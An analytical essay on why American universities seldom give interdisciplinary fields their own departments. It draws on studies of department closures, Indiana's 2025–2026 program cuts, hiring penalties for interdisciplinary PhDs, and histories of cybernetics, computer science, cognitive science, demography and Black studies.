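Osley-Thomas found that at universities that award doctorates, departments in practical fields closed nearly four times as fast as liberal arts departments. The ratio was about 2.5 when he also counted departments that universities had cut to a programme or removed from a joint department. Universities also opened practical departments faster, so the total number did not collapse, a pattern he describes as churning. Practical fields gain and lose departments with demand, while shared ideas about what a university should contain protect the liberal arts.

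Osley-Thomas's most useful comparison concerns degrees with few students. Between 1984 and 2012, universities were far more likely to close a small engineering programme than a small language programme. He takes this as evidence that institutional culture protects programmes, but required courses may explain much of the difference. Professors of French teach many students who will never major in French, so a college that closes the major still needs somebody to teach the language and saves little money. Engineering schools may also be more willing to close a programme such as nuclear engineering because they would still teach other kinds of engineering, whereas a college that closes French may have no French.

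The protection has limits. Osley-Thomas cites another study by Brint and colleagues, which found that fifteen undergraduate programmes, only two of them practical, declined between 1971 and 2006, both absolutely and relative to the growing number of colleges. The largest losses were in Romance and Germanic languages, history and sociology. The two findings are compatible if colleges often drop a major but keep the professors, for example in a department of modern languages.

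Neither study shows whether universities close interdisciplinary departments first. Osley-Thomas sorted departments into broad groups, none of them for interdisciplinary fields.

### Indiana in 2025 and 2026

A new Indiana law requires public institutions to get permission from a state commission to keep any bachelor's degree that averages fewer than fifteen graduates a year over three years. Legislators added the rule to the state budget bill at the last minute, according to Axios's *Hundreds of degree programs axed at IU, Purdue and other public colleges* (2025). The threshold is ten graduates for an associate degree and seven for a master's, according to the Indiana Commission for Higher Education's *Final Recommendations 2025-2026 Academic Program Under-Threshold Review* (2026).

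Before the first review, universities agreed to eliminate 75 programmes, suspend 101 and merge 232 (Indiana Commission for Higher Education, 2025). Together these made up nearly a fifth of the degrees that the state's public institutions had offered, according to Axios. But more than half were to be merged, and 68 of the 75 eliminated had no students, so the cuts were smaller than the total suggests.

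The formal review in April 2026 went further. Higher Ed Dive reported that about 370 programmes would merge and 210 would close or stop admitting students, together roughly a quarter of all programmes. Some of these may also be in the 2025 count, because that count included promises to merge later. The Indiana Commission for Higher Education (2026) defended the decision by noting that very few students took these degrees. Governor Mike Braun said that higher education should match the jobs of the future.

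If Abbott is right, we should expect universities to give up interdisciplinary degrees before degrees in the old disciplines. The statewide totals can't confirm this, because they group programmes by outcome, not by field. But the rule makes no exception for old disciplines, and national averages suggest that many would fail it.

| Field | Bachelor's degrees in a year | Institutions offering the degree | Average graduates per institution |
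|---|---|---|---|
| General biology | 54,384 | 1,345 | 40 |
| Spanish | 8,918 | 888 | 10 |
| Ecology | 534 | 114 | 5 |
| French | 2,492 | 696 | 4 |
| German | 1,019 | 440 | 2 |

These averages are approximate because they come from Jacobs's figures for 2008 to 2011, and Indiana's large universities would do better than the average college. Still, a typical French or German degree is about as exposed to such a law as a typical ecology degree. The size of the major matters more under the law than whether the field is a discipline.

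A merger harms the field more than it harms students. A student can still learn French from the same professors within a broader languages degree. But when one of those professors retires, the department may prefer to hire a specialist in Spanish, and the remaining French professors can no longer argue that a French major depends on the post. One state cannot do much damage to a national discipline this way, but if many states passed similar laws, French would lose the advantage of being offered almost everywhere, and its doctoral graduates would have fewer places to apply.

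Braun has since signed another law, which requires public colleges to end degrees whose graduates earn little unless they obtain a waiver. Brint and colleagues found that salary growth had almost no relation to which fields spread between 1980 and 2000, except perhaps after a ten-year delay. Indiana is now forcing its public colleges to respond to pay, which American colleges had largely ignored.

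### What could break the link

A long fall in enrolment would probably hurt small colleges first. American births peaked in 2007, so the number of eighteen-year-olds should fall from about 2025. A department of 28 can lose several professors and still teach its major, but a department of two may have to drop it after one retirement. If many small colleges stopped offering physics, doctoral students in physics at research universities would have fewer places to work after graduating, even if their own departments stayed full.

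Students can also earn a bachelor's degree without choosing a discipline, by combining courses from several departments in a general studies program. American colleges awarded 58,472 of these degrees in 2000, about three times as many as in 1980. Departments still teach these students but can't count them as majors. The students take many more introductory courses than advanced ones, so they give a dean less reason to hire a specialist.

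A more serious threat to the mechanism is that colleges can use instructors without permanent posts to teach the same students. Cantwell and colleagues found that the total number of humanities teachers grew nationally for most of the period after 1997, while the number of research professors per humanities department stayed roughly level after the recession. They link the stability of departments to the growing pool of instructors without permanent posts. Many of these instructors have PhDs in the discipline, so the discipline still supplies the teachers, but they have little say in whom the department hires next.

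In the hypothetical department, majors filled 150 places and students meeting the college's requirement filled 1,000. If lecturers on short contracts taught all the required courses, the department would need one professor instead of nearly eight, though its enrolments, major and catalogue listing would stay the same.

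## Why interdisciplinary fields seldom get departments of their own

A new field needs both a major and a market for its PhDs. Colleges have opened many interdisciplinary programmes, and some, such as women's studies, spread quickly. But these programmes often borrow their professors from older departments, and few interdisciplinary fields have built a national set of departments that hire one another's graduates.

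Abbott gives two reasons why interdisciplinary fields seldom get their own departments. Interdisciplinary researchers still have to find work in disciplinary departments, which pulls them and their students back towards a discipline. He also argues that knowledge built around one problem is less abstract than knowledge built around a theory or method, so it is harder to apply to other problems.

Suppose a doctoral student studies water shortages using earth science, economics and law. When she applies to an economics department, the committee compares her with candidates who studied only economics. If it hires her anyway, she will teach economics, and her doctoral students will receive PhDs in economics rather than in water shortages.

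If a drought ends, or funders lose interest in it, much of what a specialist in that drought knows about the river loses its audience. An economist who worked on the same river can apply his methods for estimating demand to electricity or housing. Abbott calls the economist's kind of knowledge "problem-portable" and expects it to win when the two kinds compete. He adds that there are far more problems than disciplines, so universities organized around problems would split into too many small units. One university might have a department of water shortages and another a department of ageing, and neither could hire the other's graduates.

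### The "standing wave"

Abbott thinks that interdisciplinary research appeared at about the same time as the disciplines, though critics often present it as a new remedy for disciplines that have grown rigid with age. He describes interdisciplinarity as a "standing wave", like the wave on a plucked guitar string. The string keeps moving up and down, but the wave doesn't travel along it because the ends stay still. In the same way, disciplines keep producing interdisciplinary work, which never dies out or replaces them.

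The dates support him. Calhoun's *Integrating the social sciences* traces the first explicit statement of the idea to the discussions that led to the creation in 1923 of the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American body that promotes research. Sociologists had formed their own national association only eighteen years earlier. By 1930 the council's stated policy was to concentrate on social problems that no single discipline could analyse adequately. Jacobs found many of today's complaints about disciplines in a volume from the 1960s, in which the psychologist Donald Campbell objected that they crowd specialists together in some areas and leave gaps in others.

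Disciplines can also absorb interdisciplinary work without reorganizing much. Behavioural economics, which uses psychology to explain why people depart from the rational choices of economic theory, won the psychologist Daniel Kahneman a Nobel prize in economics in 2002. Yet Jacobs (2013), in *Disciplines and Interdisciplinarity in Research Universities*, found it only among the 891 sub-specialties in the American Economic Association's classification of research, not among the 20 major domains or 134 specialty areas. An economist can now make a career in the field without leaving an economics department.

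The image of a standing wave, which keeps roughly the same height, fits less well in one respect, because interdisciplinary research has been growing, at least by the usual measures. In biomedicine it has grown slowly since the 1980s. Abbott's argument is compatible with some growth, as long as the new work doesn't acquire departments.

### What happens to interdisciplinary researchers

If Abbott is right about jobs, interdisciplinary PhDs should do worse in disciplinary departments than otherwise similar specialists. In *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, Xiang Zheng and colleagues tested this on the 32,977 American professors already mentioned. They scored each person's doctoral research on the Rao-Stirling index, which runs from 0 to 1. The index is normally calculated from references:

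$$\text{score} = \sum_{i \neq j} p_i \, p_j \, d_{ij}$$

Here *p* is the share of a person's references in a field, and *d* is the distance between two fields, which is large if researchers seldom cite them together. Someone who cites only one field scores 0. Someone who splits their references equally between two fields at a distance of 0.9 scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which was about the average for professors outside the top fifth of universities.

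Zheng and colleagues then compared people who had finished their doctorates in the same year at similarly ranked universities, adjusting for personal characteristics, advisers and collaborators.

| Field | Change in the odds of a post at a top-5% university for each extra 0.1 on the index |
|---|---|
| Life and earth sciences | −13.1% |
| Biology and health | −12.4% |
| Physics and engineering | −11.2% |
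| Social sciences | −10.5% |
| Mathematics and computing | no comparable penalty |

These effects are smaller than they look because they are changes in odds, not probabilities. For a candidate with a 10 percent chance of such a post, a 12 percent fall in the odds reduces the chance to about 8.9 percent. The penalty was also smaller when the definition of a top university included the top 20 percent rather than the top 5 percent.

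The penalty for interdisciplinary research fell mainly on people who took jobs in the field where they had trained. For people who moved to another field, such research made little difference, and in the social sciences and the life and earth sciences it slightly raised the chance of moving to a distant field at a top university. Outsiders did better at the top 5 percent of universities, where people who had changed fields made up 29.6 percent of new professors, compared with 22 percent overall. So a leading political science department may well hire an economist who does economics, but it seems wary of a political scientist whose work is half ecology.

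A modest penalty at a few universities could still matter a great deal, because those universities train so many professors. The top tenth had trained 40 percent of the people in the sample. If these departments prefer specialists, specialists will advise a large share of the next generation's doctoral students. Zheng and colleagues also found that departments whose existing professors did more interdisciplinary work tended to hire more interdisciplinary people, with a correlation of 0.37 in the social sciences and 0.32 in biology and health. This fits the explanation that committees choose work they know how to judge, though interdisciplinary candidates may also apply where they expect to be welcome.

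Like the hiring census, this sample leaves out everyone who never found a tenure-track post. *Slow Convergence* (Berkes, Marion and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to showing what happens to them. The researchers followed 154,021 people who received biomedical PhDs between 1970 and 2013 and recorded when each one stopped publishing. Of the 1 percent whose early work was most interdisciplinary, half had stopped within about eight years. For those between the 10th and 75th percentiles of interdisciplinarity, it took more than twenty years for half to stop. The interdisciplinary researchers who went on publishing became less interdisciplinary on average, as we would expect if they had to satisfy disciplinary colleagues.

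This gap is much larger than the one in hiring, but it compares a small extreme group with a broad middle. A student with one short paper is more likely to get an extreme score than a student with six papers, and more likely to stop publishing soon whatever her topic. A biomedical researcher who stops publishing may have taken a well-paid job at a drug company. Weinberg, Berkes and colleagues wrote in *Research institutions tout the value of scholarship that crosses disciplines*, an article for a general audience, that academia pushes such people out. That may be true of many of them, but publication records don't show whether someone was pushed out or preferred to leave.

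The evidence on promotion comes from Italy, where a national panel in each field must approve candidates before a university can appoint them to senior posts. Fini, Jourdan and colleagues (2023), in *A New Take on the Categorical Imperative*, found that these panels penalized candidates whose work spanned several disciplines, especially the most accomplished ones. This is hard to explain by saying that committees can't judge unfamiliar work, because a strong record should make judgment easier. Turner's view of disciplines as cartels fits the finding better, since a successful outsider threatens a field's boundaries more than an unsuccessful one. But panels that control entry for a whole country may behave differently from an American department choosing a colleague.

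Interdisciplinary researchers don't always see the problem this way. Early-career researchers who answered the survey in *Navigating interdisciplinary coastal research in the UK* ranked lack of recognition for interdisciplinarity among their least common difficulties. Half had experienced a lack of jobs and strong competition for them, and 45 percent mentioned short-term contracts. Young historians might give much the same answers, and since the survey had no comparison group of specialists, it can't show whether coastal researchers face a worse job market than specialists do.

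The evidence supports Abbott's argument about jobs, and the effects are clearest at leading universities and among the most interdisciplinary people. The evidence doesn't show that most interdisciplinary PhDs fail.

### Whether problem-centred knowledge fails to travel

Medicine is an obvious challenge to the abstraction argument. It is organized around a practical problem, illness, and its schools are older than almost every department in the arts and sciences. Engineering schools also teach people to solve practical problems, and nobody expects them to be absorbed into physics departments.

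Abbott made an exception for fields that address stable social problems with strong institutions behind them, and gave criminology as his example. Medicine fits the exception easily. People keep falling ill, hospitals pay doctors, and states require a licence that only medical schools can prepare people for. Engineering has a similar advantage, because companies employ most of its graduates. But if such fields last because their problems last and somebody pays to have them solved, then abstraction does not decide whether they survive. Even criminology is only a partial success by the test of hiring, since it still takes many of its professors from other fields.

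Medicine and engineering have also produced much abstract knowledge. A pharmacologist can use the same curve to relate dose and response for thousands of drugs, and an engineer can apply control theory to an aircraft or a thermostat. Working on one kind of problem for a long time may be a good way to find general methods. Someone who studies water shortages might find some too, if her field lasted long enough.

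Some established disciplines aren't very abstract. A historian of medieval Egypt can't apply a general theory of history to eighteenth-century Peru, but history has departments all over the United States. Languages are an even clearer example. Jacobs assumes that all languages have equal intellectual standing, yet Spanish is a discipline in American universities and Swahili is not. Spanish has enough students nationwide to keep many departments hiring Spanish PhDs.

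A field can have methods that are useful in other disciplines and still not get its own departments. Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for studying the time until an event such as a death or a breakdown, is regularly used in demography, cancer research and engineering, yet demography has almost no departments. Calhoun describes how quantitative methods spread through most of the social sciences from the 1960s, partly because graduate programmes trained many more people to use them. Once sociologists can teach statistics to other sociologists, they have less need to send students to a separate department. Useful methods can therefore work against a field, because other disciplines can adopt them without hiring the field's people.

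Something similar happened to area studies, the interdisciplinary study of world regions such as Latin America or South Asia. Its critics in the 1970s complained that it studied local particulars while the disciplines looked for general laws. But Calhoun lists several ideas that scholars in many disciplines took up and used far from the region where they began. Benedict Anderson's account of nations as "imagined communities" drew on Southeast Asian studies, and Latin American problems gave rise to dependency theory, which explains poverty in some countries by their economic ties to richer ones. Yet most area studies fields still could not appoint professors, and Calhoun concludes that a field without the means to reproduce itself is at the mercy of disciplines, which can claim its work, ignore it or borrow from it.

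Abbott's argument is more convincing as a claim about what hiring committees respect. As sociology, political science and especially economics moved towards quantitative methods and universal laws, their members came to see a colleague's commitment to area studies as divided loyalty. A committee that values abstraction will prefer the economist to the expert on one river, whether or not the economist's knowledge is more useful elsewhere. In that form the argument helps explain hiring, though it need not apply in departments with other preferences.

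A contributor to the blog i2Insights has proposed getting around this difficulty by collecting the skills that interdisciplinary teams use on complex problems such as illicit drug use, and making them a recognized expertise with an established role in universities. Problem-centred researchers would then have a portable expertise, but if demography is any guide, they would also need departments willing to hire people for it.

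### Research centres

Universities usually respond to an important new topic by opening a research centre. In *Interdisciplinarity: A Critical Assessment* (2009), Jacobs and the sociologist Scott Frickel counted 2,366 centres at 25 leading American universities, an average of about 95 each. Jacobs later counted 140 on Northwestern University's website and 77 on Princeton's, though such totals depend on whether one counts centres inside larger institutes separately.

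The director of a research centre can win grants, pay for postdoctoral researchers (people on short research contracts after the PhD), hold seminars and bring together professors from several departments. But without the power to grant tenure, the centre can't keep the people it trains. When a postdoctoral researcher's contract ends, she has to apply to a department, and the centre has little say in whether the department hires her. Even when a university sets aside several new posts for a topic, each professor normally joins a department, whose members later review her for tenure.

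The history of area studies shows how much depends on who makes the appointments, even when a field is well funded. The Ford Foundation put nearly $300 million into area studies, beginning with a fellowship programme in 1950, and the federal government also invested heavily. The money supported centres for different world regions, but Calhoun notes that these usually could not appoint professors. A few universities set up separate departments, but many more left appointments, promotions and PhDs to the disciplines.

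This worked well enough while universities were growing, because a political science department with several vacancies could use one to hire a specialist on Africa. After the recession of the mid-1970s there were far fewer vacancies. The money for area programmes had paid for research and training but had not given them control over posts. Departments tightened their standards for tenure and gave less credit for work outside the discipline. Graduate students also came to depend more on teaching assistantships, which departments controlled, than on fellowships from area programmes. Economists who kept a strong interest in one region often ended up in interdisciplinary programmes or outside universities, for example at the World Bank.

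Centres are also easier to close than departments, because closing one seldom means dismissing tenured professors. In 2024 Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, a centre that studied risks from advanced AI among other things. Jacobs (2014), in *New book — In Defense of Disciplines, by Jerry A. Jacobs*, regards interdisciplinary arrangements as more specialized and transitional than most people realize. He sees no great harm in this. In his view, universities combine stable departments for training people with flexible centres for research that crosses between them. A centre that lasts ten years is a sensible way to study a topic that matters for only ten years.

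Diana Rhoten, in the SSRC's *Interdisciplinary research trend or transition*, blames universities instead. She finds plenty of support among funders and administrators and plenty of motivation among scientists, but says that universities adopt interdisciplinary research piecemeal rather than reforming themselves thoroughly. Abbott would presumably reply that a university has good reason to hold back, since its graduates would suffer if it were the only one to reorganize its departments.

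In 2009 Mark Taylor, a professor of religion at Columbia, proposed replacing departments with temporary groups of professors, each of which would come up for review or closure after seven years. Crooked Timber's *Department and punish* (2009) quotes an academic administrator who asked where the members of these groups would get their disciplinary expertise, and who expected the change to make graduates even less employable. Many people take about seven years to finish a PhD, so a student could enter the job market just as her programme closed. Jacobs worries that such arrangements move decisions from professors to senior administrators. The choice of which topics get a group is more likely to fall to a dean than to professors whose groups are about to end.

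### Rival accounts

Richard Whitley, in *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984, revised in 2000), doubts that disciplines still have this much control, at least in the natural sciences. He treats a scientific field as an organization in which people work for reputation among their colleagues. A discipline is strong when the same group controls reputations, training and jobs. He argues that since the Second World War, different groups have come to control these in much of natural science. Government agencies pay for research, laboratories combine people from several fields, and scientists earn their reputations in research areas that cross departments. A chemistry department might then keep its name and its major while people outside it largely decide what counts as good chemistry.

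If Whitley is right, interdisciplinary work should hurt candidates' job prospects less in the natural sciences than in the social sciences. Zheng and colleagues found no such advantage in hiring. The penalties in biology, physics and the life and earth sciences were slightly larger than in the social sciences, though the differences are small. Berkes and colleagues also found their early departures in biomedicine, where Whitley's account should apply best. Mathematics and computing is the exception, but it had the least interdisciplinary doctoral research of the five fields, so it is hardly the kind of science he meant. He may still be right about who sets research goals, since a discipline can lose control of its topics but keep control of its posts, and Abbott's argument depends mainly on the posts.

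Steve Fuller, a philosopher and sociologist of science at the University of Warwick, sees disciplines as what remains of earlier, more ambitious projects. The founders of those projects wanted to change how people understood the world, and universities later turned the projects into courses and careers. Fuller therefore treats interdisciplinary inquiry as the source of disciplines, while Abbott treats it as something disciplines constantly produce. Computer science fits Fuller's account fairly well, since mathematicians and electrical engineers had worked together on computing before it had departments.

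Deciding between them would require listing the interdisciplinary projects of some period, such as the 1950s, and counting how many later had departments across the country. A high share would favour Fuller. The list would have to include failed projects, which are hard to find because they leave fewer journals and societies behind. Calhoun thinks that interdisciplinary work only occasionally grows into a field, and the slow change in the list of departments also suggests a low share. Even so, Fuller could be right about where disciplines come from, as long as most such projects fail.

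Frickel and Neil Gross (2005), in *A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements*, compare new fields to social movements. They define a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. They expect one to begin when people of high standing are dissatisfied with the main ideas of their day. It is more likely to succeed if its members can get jobs, money and prestige, if they can recruit in places such as laboratories and conferences, and if they present their ideas in terms that matter to other scholars. Movements are temporary, since a successful one settles into an ordinary field and an unsuccessful one breaks up.

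On this account new fields should arrive in bursts, whereas a standing wave suggests a steady supply. The slow, apparently steady rise of interdisciplinary research in biomedicine can't settle the question, because many bursts in different years would add up to a smooth curve. A better test would be whether each field's societies, journals and programmes appeared within a few years of one another, and whether prominent critics of the existing disciplines founded them.

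A clear pattern of bursts would not refute Abbott, since he could accept that movements start new fields and still deny that enthusiasm keeps them going. A better test would compare movements that began with similar money and prestige, where some gained majors and posts of their own and others did not. If both kinds lasted equally well for thirty or forty years, control over hiring and teaching would matter much less than Abbott thought.

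## What became of five interdisciplinary fields

Cybernetics, computer science, cognitive science, demography and Black studies all drew their first American researchers from several older disciplines and found money or political support early. Today computer science has departments almost everywhere, cybernetics has almost none, and the other three are somewhere in between. Abbott's argument suggests asking who paid for each field, whether it won an undergraduate major, whether it hired its own PhDs, and where its people and ideas are now. Five well-known fields can illustrate his mechanism but can't show how often it holds, because most interdisciplinary projects never become famous enough for anyone to write their history.

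### Cybernetics

Cybernetics is the study of how animals, machines and organizations steer themselves by responding to the results of their actions. Someone reaching for a cup, for example, watches the gap between hand and cup and corrects the movement as the gap closes. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had worked during the Second World War on aiming anti-aircraft guns, which need similar corrections. He named the field after the Greek word for steersman and made it famous with his 1948 book *Cybernetics*.

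The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity, paid for ten conferences on cybernetics between 1946 and 1953. The neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch chaired them, and the participants included the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. The foundation was funding discussion, however, and after each conference Wiener went back to a mathematics department and Mead to a museum. Neither could offer a student a career in cybernetics. A student who wanted one had to take a PhD in another field and then convince a committee of psychologists or engineers to hire them.

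The best-known American centre for cybernetics, the Biological Computer Laboratory, opened in 1958 inside the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. It depended on research grants, many of them military, and these became scarce after 1969, when Congress told the Defense Department to stop paying for research without a clear military purpose. The laboratory closed in the mid-1970s, around the time its director, Heinz von Foerster, retired. It had no majors to teach, so the university had little reason to replace him with another cyberneticist.

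By then cybernetics also had a rival in artificial intelligence. John McCarthy, who organized a summer workshop on thinking machines at Dartmouth College in 1956, later said he chose the name partly to avoid being associated with cybernetics. Researchers who adopted it won large Defense Department grants, and many found posts in the computer science departments that opened in the 1960s.

Cybernetics is a clear case of reabsorption, in which an interdisciplinary field's people and topics return to existing disciplines. Today's neural networks descend from a mathematical model of nerve cells that McCulloch published with Walter Pitts in 1943. Control engineers, neuroscientists and family therapists all took ideas from cybernetics, but very few Americans could make a living as cyberneticists.

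Soviet writers denounced cybernetics as a pseudoscience in the early 1950s, but the authorities changed their minds later in the decade. An Institute of Cybernetics opened in Kyiv in 1962, and in 1970 Moscow State University opened a faculty of computational mathematics and cybernetics that still exists. A central government could create institutions and posts together, without waiting for hundreds of universities to agree. This supports Abbott's view that the American pattern depends on American conditions. In Britain, the University of Reading ran a cybernetics department for decades, but there were hardly any other such departments to exchange graduates with, and the university eventually folded it into a larger school.

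### Computer science

Computer science came out of the same wartime research, and von Neumann was important to both fields. In the 1950s most universities with a computer kept it in a computing centre, where mathematicians and engineers ran it for the rest of the university. IBM cut the price of one popular machine by as much as 60 percent for universities that agreed to teach computing. Federal agencies paid for more machines and much of the research.

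Computing might have ended up like cybernetics if it had stayed in those centres. But Purdue opened the first American computer science department in 1962, and Stanford followed in 1965, the year American universities awarded their first PhDs in the subject. In 1968 the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's professional society, published a model undergraduate curriculum. This gave colleges with no computer scientists a list of courses to offer and a reason to hire someone to teach them.

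Some people doubted that computer science deserved a department. In 1967 Allen Newell, Alan Perlis and Herbert Simon, who had helped build up computing at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, wrote to the journal *Science* to answer the objection that there could be no science of a man-made instrument. Critics could not settle the matter, because students were enrolling and companies were hiring them. In Brint and colleagues' sample, the number of computer science units doubled between 1980 and 2000. The number of American bachelor's degrees in computing passed 100,000 a year in the early 2020s, about ten times as many as in 1980.

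Computer science took decades longer to staff itself with its own PhDs than to establish a major. Even around 1980, American universities produced only about 250 computer science PhDs a year, and companies were competing to hire them. The 2004 faculty survey still found many computer science professors who had trained in other fields, more than forty years after Purdue opened its department. The major could come first because departments kept the faculty posts in the meantime. A mathematician whom a computer science department hired in 1965 taught its majors and supervised its PhD students, some of whom later replaced people like him.

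### Cognitive science

Cognitive science also began in the 1950s and inherited some of the same ideas. *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic* (Gentner, 2019) describes how young psychologists at Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies met the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Nelson Goodman and discovered Wiener's work. The new field treated thinking as a kind of computation, in which the mind forms representations of the world and works on them step by step.

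The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation spent roughly $15 million to $20 million on cognitive science, starting in the late 1970s. Its 1978 report listed six contributing disciplines: psychology, artificial intelligence, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy and anthropology. The psychologists Allan Collins and Don Norman and the artificial intelligence researchers Roger Schank and Eugene Charniak founded the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977. Collins, Norman and Schank set up the Cognitive Science Society in 1979. The field closely followed the pattern Jacobs describes for the most successful interdisciplinary fields, which quickly acquire national meetings and journals, as disciplines do, but usually not control of faculty hiring.

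Unlike cybernetics, cognitive science also became an undergraduate major. By the end of the twentieth century, more than 40 leading universities and colleges had programmes, according to *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science*. But most of these were shared between departments, and only a few universities had a cognitive science department.

Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *What happened to cognitive science?*, concluded that the project of the field's founders had failed. They examined who wrote for the journal *Cognitive Science*, which journals it cited and was cited by, where professors in cognitive science departments had trained, and what undergraduates had to study. They found there had never been more than a handful of PhD-granting departments, whose professors still came mainly from the founding disciplines. No professor in the departments they examined had trained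 in anthropology. In mathematics or linguistics, by contrast, professors normally have a doctorate in their own field.

The first of these departments, at the University of California, San Diego, dates from the 1980s. It surveyed its 32 professors, and 13 replied. UC San Diego's *meet the faculty* lists psychology, linguistics, computer science and neuroscience among the respondents' PhD fields. Thirteen anonymous replies are too few to show how many of the professors had a doctorate in cognitive science itself, but they fit the wider pattern.

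Núñez and colleagues compared 33 institutions in the United States and Canada that offered a bachelor's degree in cognitive science, and also found little agreement about what students should learn.

| Share of required coursework explicitly about cognitive science | Institutions |
|---|---|
| More than half | 8 |
| More than a quarter, up to half | 7 |
| Some, up to a quarter | 11 |
| None | 7 |

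No subject was a core requirement at more than 80 percent of these institutions, and no institution required anthropology. Computer science had a model curriculum six years after its first department opened, while cognitive science still had no common core after four decades.

Northwestern University's cognitive science major requires fourteen courses, according to *Enhancing CogSci training to strengthen our field* (Goldrick, 2025). Only two of the required courses are specifically for cognitive science students, and about two more such courses are optional. Other departments therefore teach at least ten of the fourteen. The programme has half of one faculty post dedicated to it. When a dean allocates posts, most of the students' classes count in favour of psychology, linguistics or computer science, so an increase in cognitive science students strengthens the case for hiring in those departments.

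Psychology gained the most. In the issues Gentner sampled, psychologists were about a quarter of the authors in *Cognitive Science* in 1978 and over half in 2008. She also cites a later analysis by the cognitive scientist Richard Cooper, which used the fields authors listed when they submitted papers. Psychology's share was even higher by that measure, though it fell from 78.0 percent in 2002–2006 to 70.7 percent in 2015–2019. The share for artificial intelligence and computer science fell from 25.3 to 11.6 percent. The shares total more than 100 percent because one paper can belong to several fields.

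There are several explanations for this, all probably partly true. Núñez and colleagues think that the other disciplines lost interest in treating the mind as a computer, leaving the psychologists who were still interested. Gentner notes that many artificial intelligence researchers now work in industry on projects that don't require a theory of human thought. Bender (2019) points out in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science* that psychology has ten to a hundred times as many potential contributors as anthropology. Abbott's argument helps explain this difference, since there are so many psychologists partly because more than a thousand American colleges teach psychology and need people to teach it. To get tenure, a young cognitive scientist in a psychology department also has to publish work that other psychologists respect.

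The paper provoked eleven commentaries in *Topics in Cognitive Science*, the society's second journal. Several commentators objected to the paper's standard of success. Gentner asked Norman and Collins whether they had meant to create a field with integrated theories. Norman said he had never expected a single coherent view of cognition, and that physics and chemistry don't have a single coherent view of their subjects either. Collins said he had wanted a journal where artificial intelligence, psychology and computational linguistics could meet. Gentner compares the field to a group of people who work on one problem but speak six different languages. She thinks they will do better by learning some of each other's languages than by inventing a new one. But she agrees that psychology has become far too dominant.

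Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, criticized the citation analysis for sorting journals into a tree. Each journal in a tree belongs to one branch, but a field that draws on six disciplines should connect to several. Since most of the authors were psychologists who mainly read psychology, the method was also likely to put their journal near psychology whatever they wrote about. Even so, Schunn saw the core cognitive science journals moving closer together and further from cognitive psychology between 2000 and 2014. Bender found anthropological work in 13 of the 42 special topics that *Topics in Cognitive Science* had published by 2018.

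Other commentators were more optimistic still. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Response to Núñez et al.’s (2019) ‘What happened to cognitive science?’* that the field was thriving in both research and education. *Missing the Forest for the Trees* described it as alive and well, but on a path its founders did not expect.

These replies make a good case that cognitive science is intellectually healthy, but they do much less to answer the evidence on hiring and teaching, which Bender largely accepts. Schunn does defend the differences between departments, such as Johns Hopkins's strength in linguistics, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's in psychology and Central European University's in neuroscience. He argues that small departments compete better by specializing. Variety also protects the field as a whole, because a fall in neuroscience funding would hurt every department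 if they all relied on neuroscience.

That may be sensible for each department, but it makes hiring one another's graduates harder. A linguist from Johns Hopkins may not be able to teach what Rensselaer needs, and a committee can't assume much about what a PhD in cognitive science has learned. Sociology departments have varied specialisms too, but nearly all need somebody to teach introductory sociology. Schunn expects the differences to shrink as the contributing disciplines settle their basic disputes, which may take a very long time. Psychologists have studied forgetting since the 1880s and, as he points out, still disagree about its main cause.

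A field can integrate its ideas without getting its own departments. Núñez and colleagues contrast cognitive science with biochemistry, which they treat as a successful case of integration, but Jacobs found that biochemistry seldom has its own department either. A contributor to The Brains Blog's *From Cognitive Science to the Mind Sciences* (2025) goes further than Núñez and colleagues and concludes from the lack of departments that there is no such science as cognitive science. By the same reasoning, demography would hardly be a science, since it also has few departments.

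### Demography

Demography has lasted longer than cognitive science, though it has even less of a place in the curriculum. American demographers founded their national association in 1931. In 1936 the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health charity, paid for an Office of Population Research at Princeton. The Rockefeller family and the Ford Foundation gave much more after the Second World War, when many American officials worried about rapid population growth in poor countries. Other universities used the money to open population centres. The association's journal, *Demography*, first appeared in 1964.

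Undergraduates played almost no part in demography's development. Berkeley created a demography department in the 1960s, closed it in the early 1970s, and later reopened it. Anyone planning a career in demography departments would have learned from the closure how risky it is to depend on one university.

Most demographers depended on sociology departments for degrees and jobs. A typical student takes a PhD in sociology while working at a population centre, which provides data, computing and colleagues. She can then apply to any sociology department that needs someone to teach statistics or the sociology of the family. The department gains a colleague who can win federal grants, and demography gains access to a job market it could not have built itself. Demography is an interstitial field, meaning an interdisciplinary field that lasts in centres and programmes between departments, without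 departments of its own.

Area studies had the same weakness over appointments and lost ground when funding fell and academic fashion changed. Demography was luckier on both counts. From the 1960s the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, took over much of the cost of population research. Because it was also interested in health, families and ageing in the United States, its funding continued after the alarm about world population faded. Demographers' methods fitted in better as sociology became more quantitative. Demographers also have employers outside universities, because governments need censuses and forecasts of pension costs.

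This arrangement has drawbacks. Sociologists decide how many demographers their departments need, and demographers who study mortality have to compete with other sociologists who study, say, religion or policing. If sociology lost students, demography would lose jobs for reasons unrelated to its own work. Still, a separate department might not serve demography better. Jacobs makes a similar point about AIDS, where laboratory scientists and epidemiologists need one another's results but can share them through conferences, review articles and research centres without a department of AIDS studies.

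### Black studies

Black studies is the study of the history, culture and social position of Black people, mainly in the United States. Unlike the other fields, it got departments through student protest.

Students at San Francisco State College went on strike from November 1968 to March 1969. Their demands included a Black studies department with its own faculty, which they won in the settlement. Students elsewhere made similar demands, and within a few years hundreds of colleges had courses or programmes. The sociologist Fabio Rojas, who tells this history in *From Black Power to Black Studies* (2007), had earlier found that rallies and demonstrations made a college more likely to create a programme, while disruptive tactics such as sit-ins had no clear effect. The San Francisco State strike may therefore have been an unusual route to a department.

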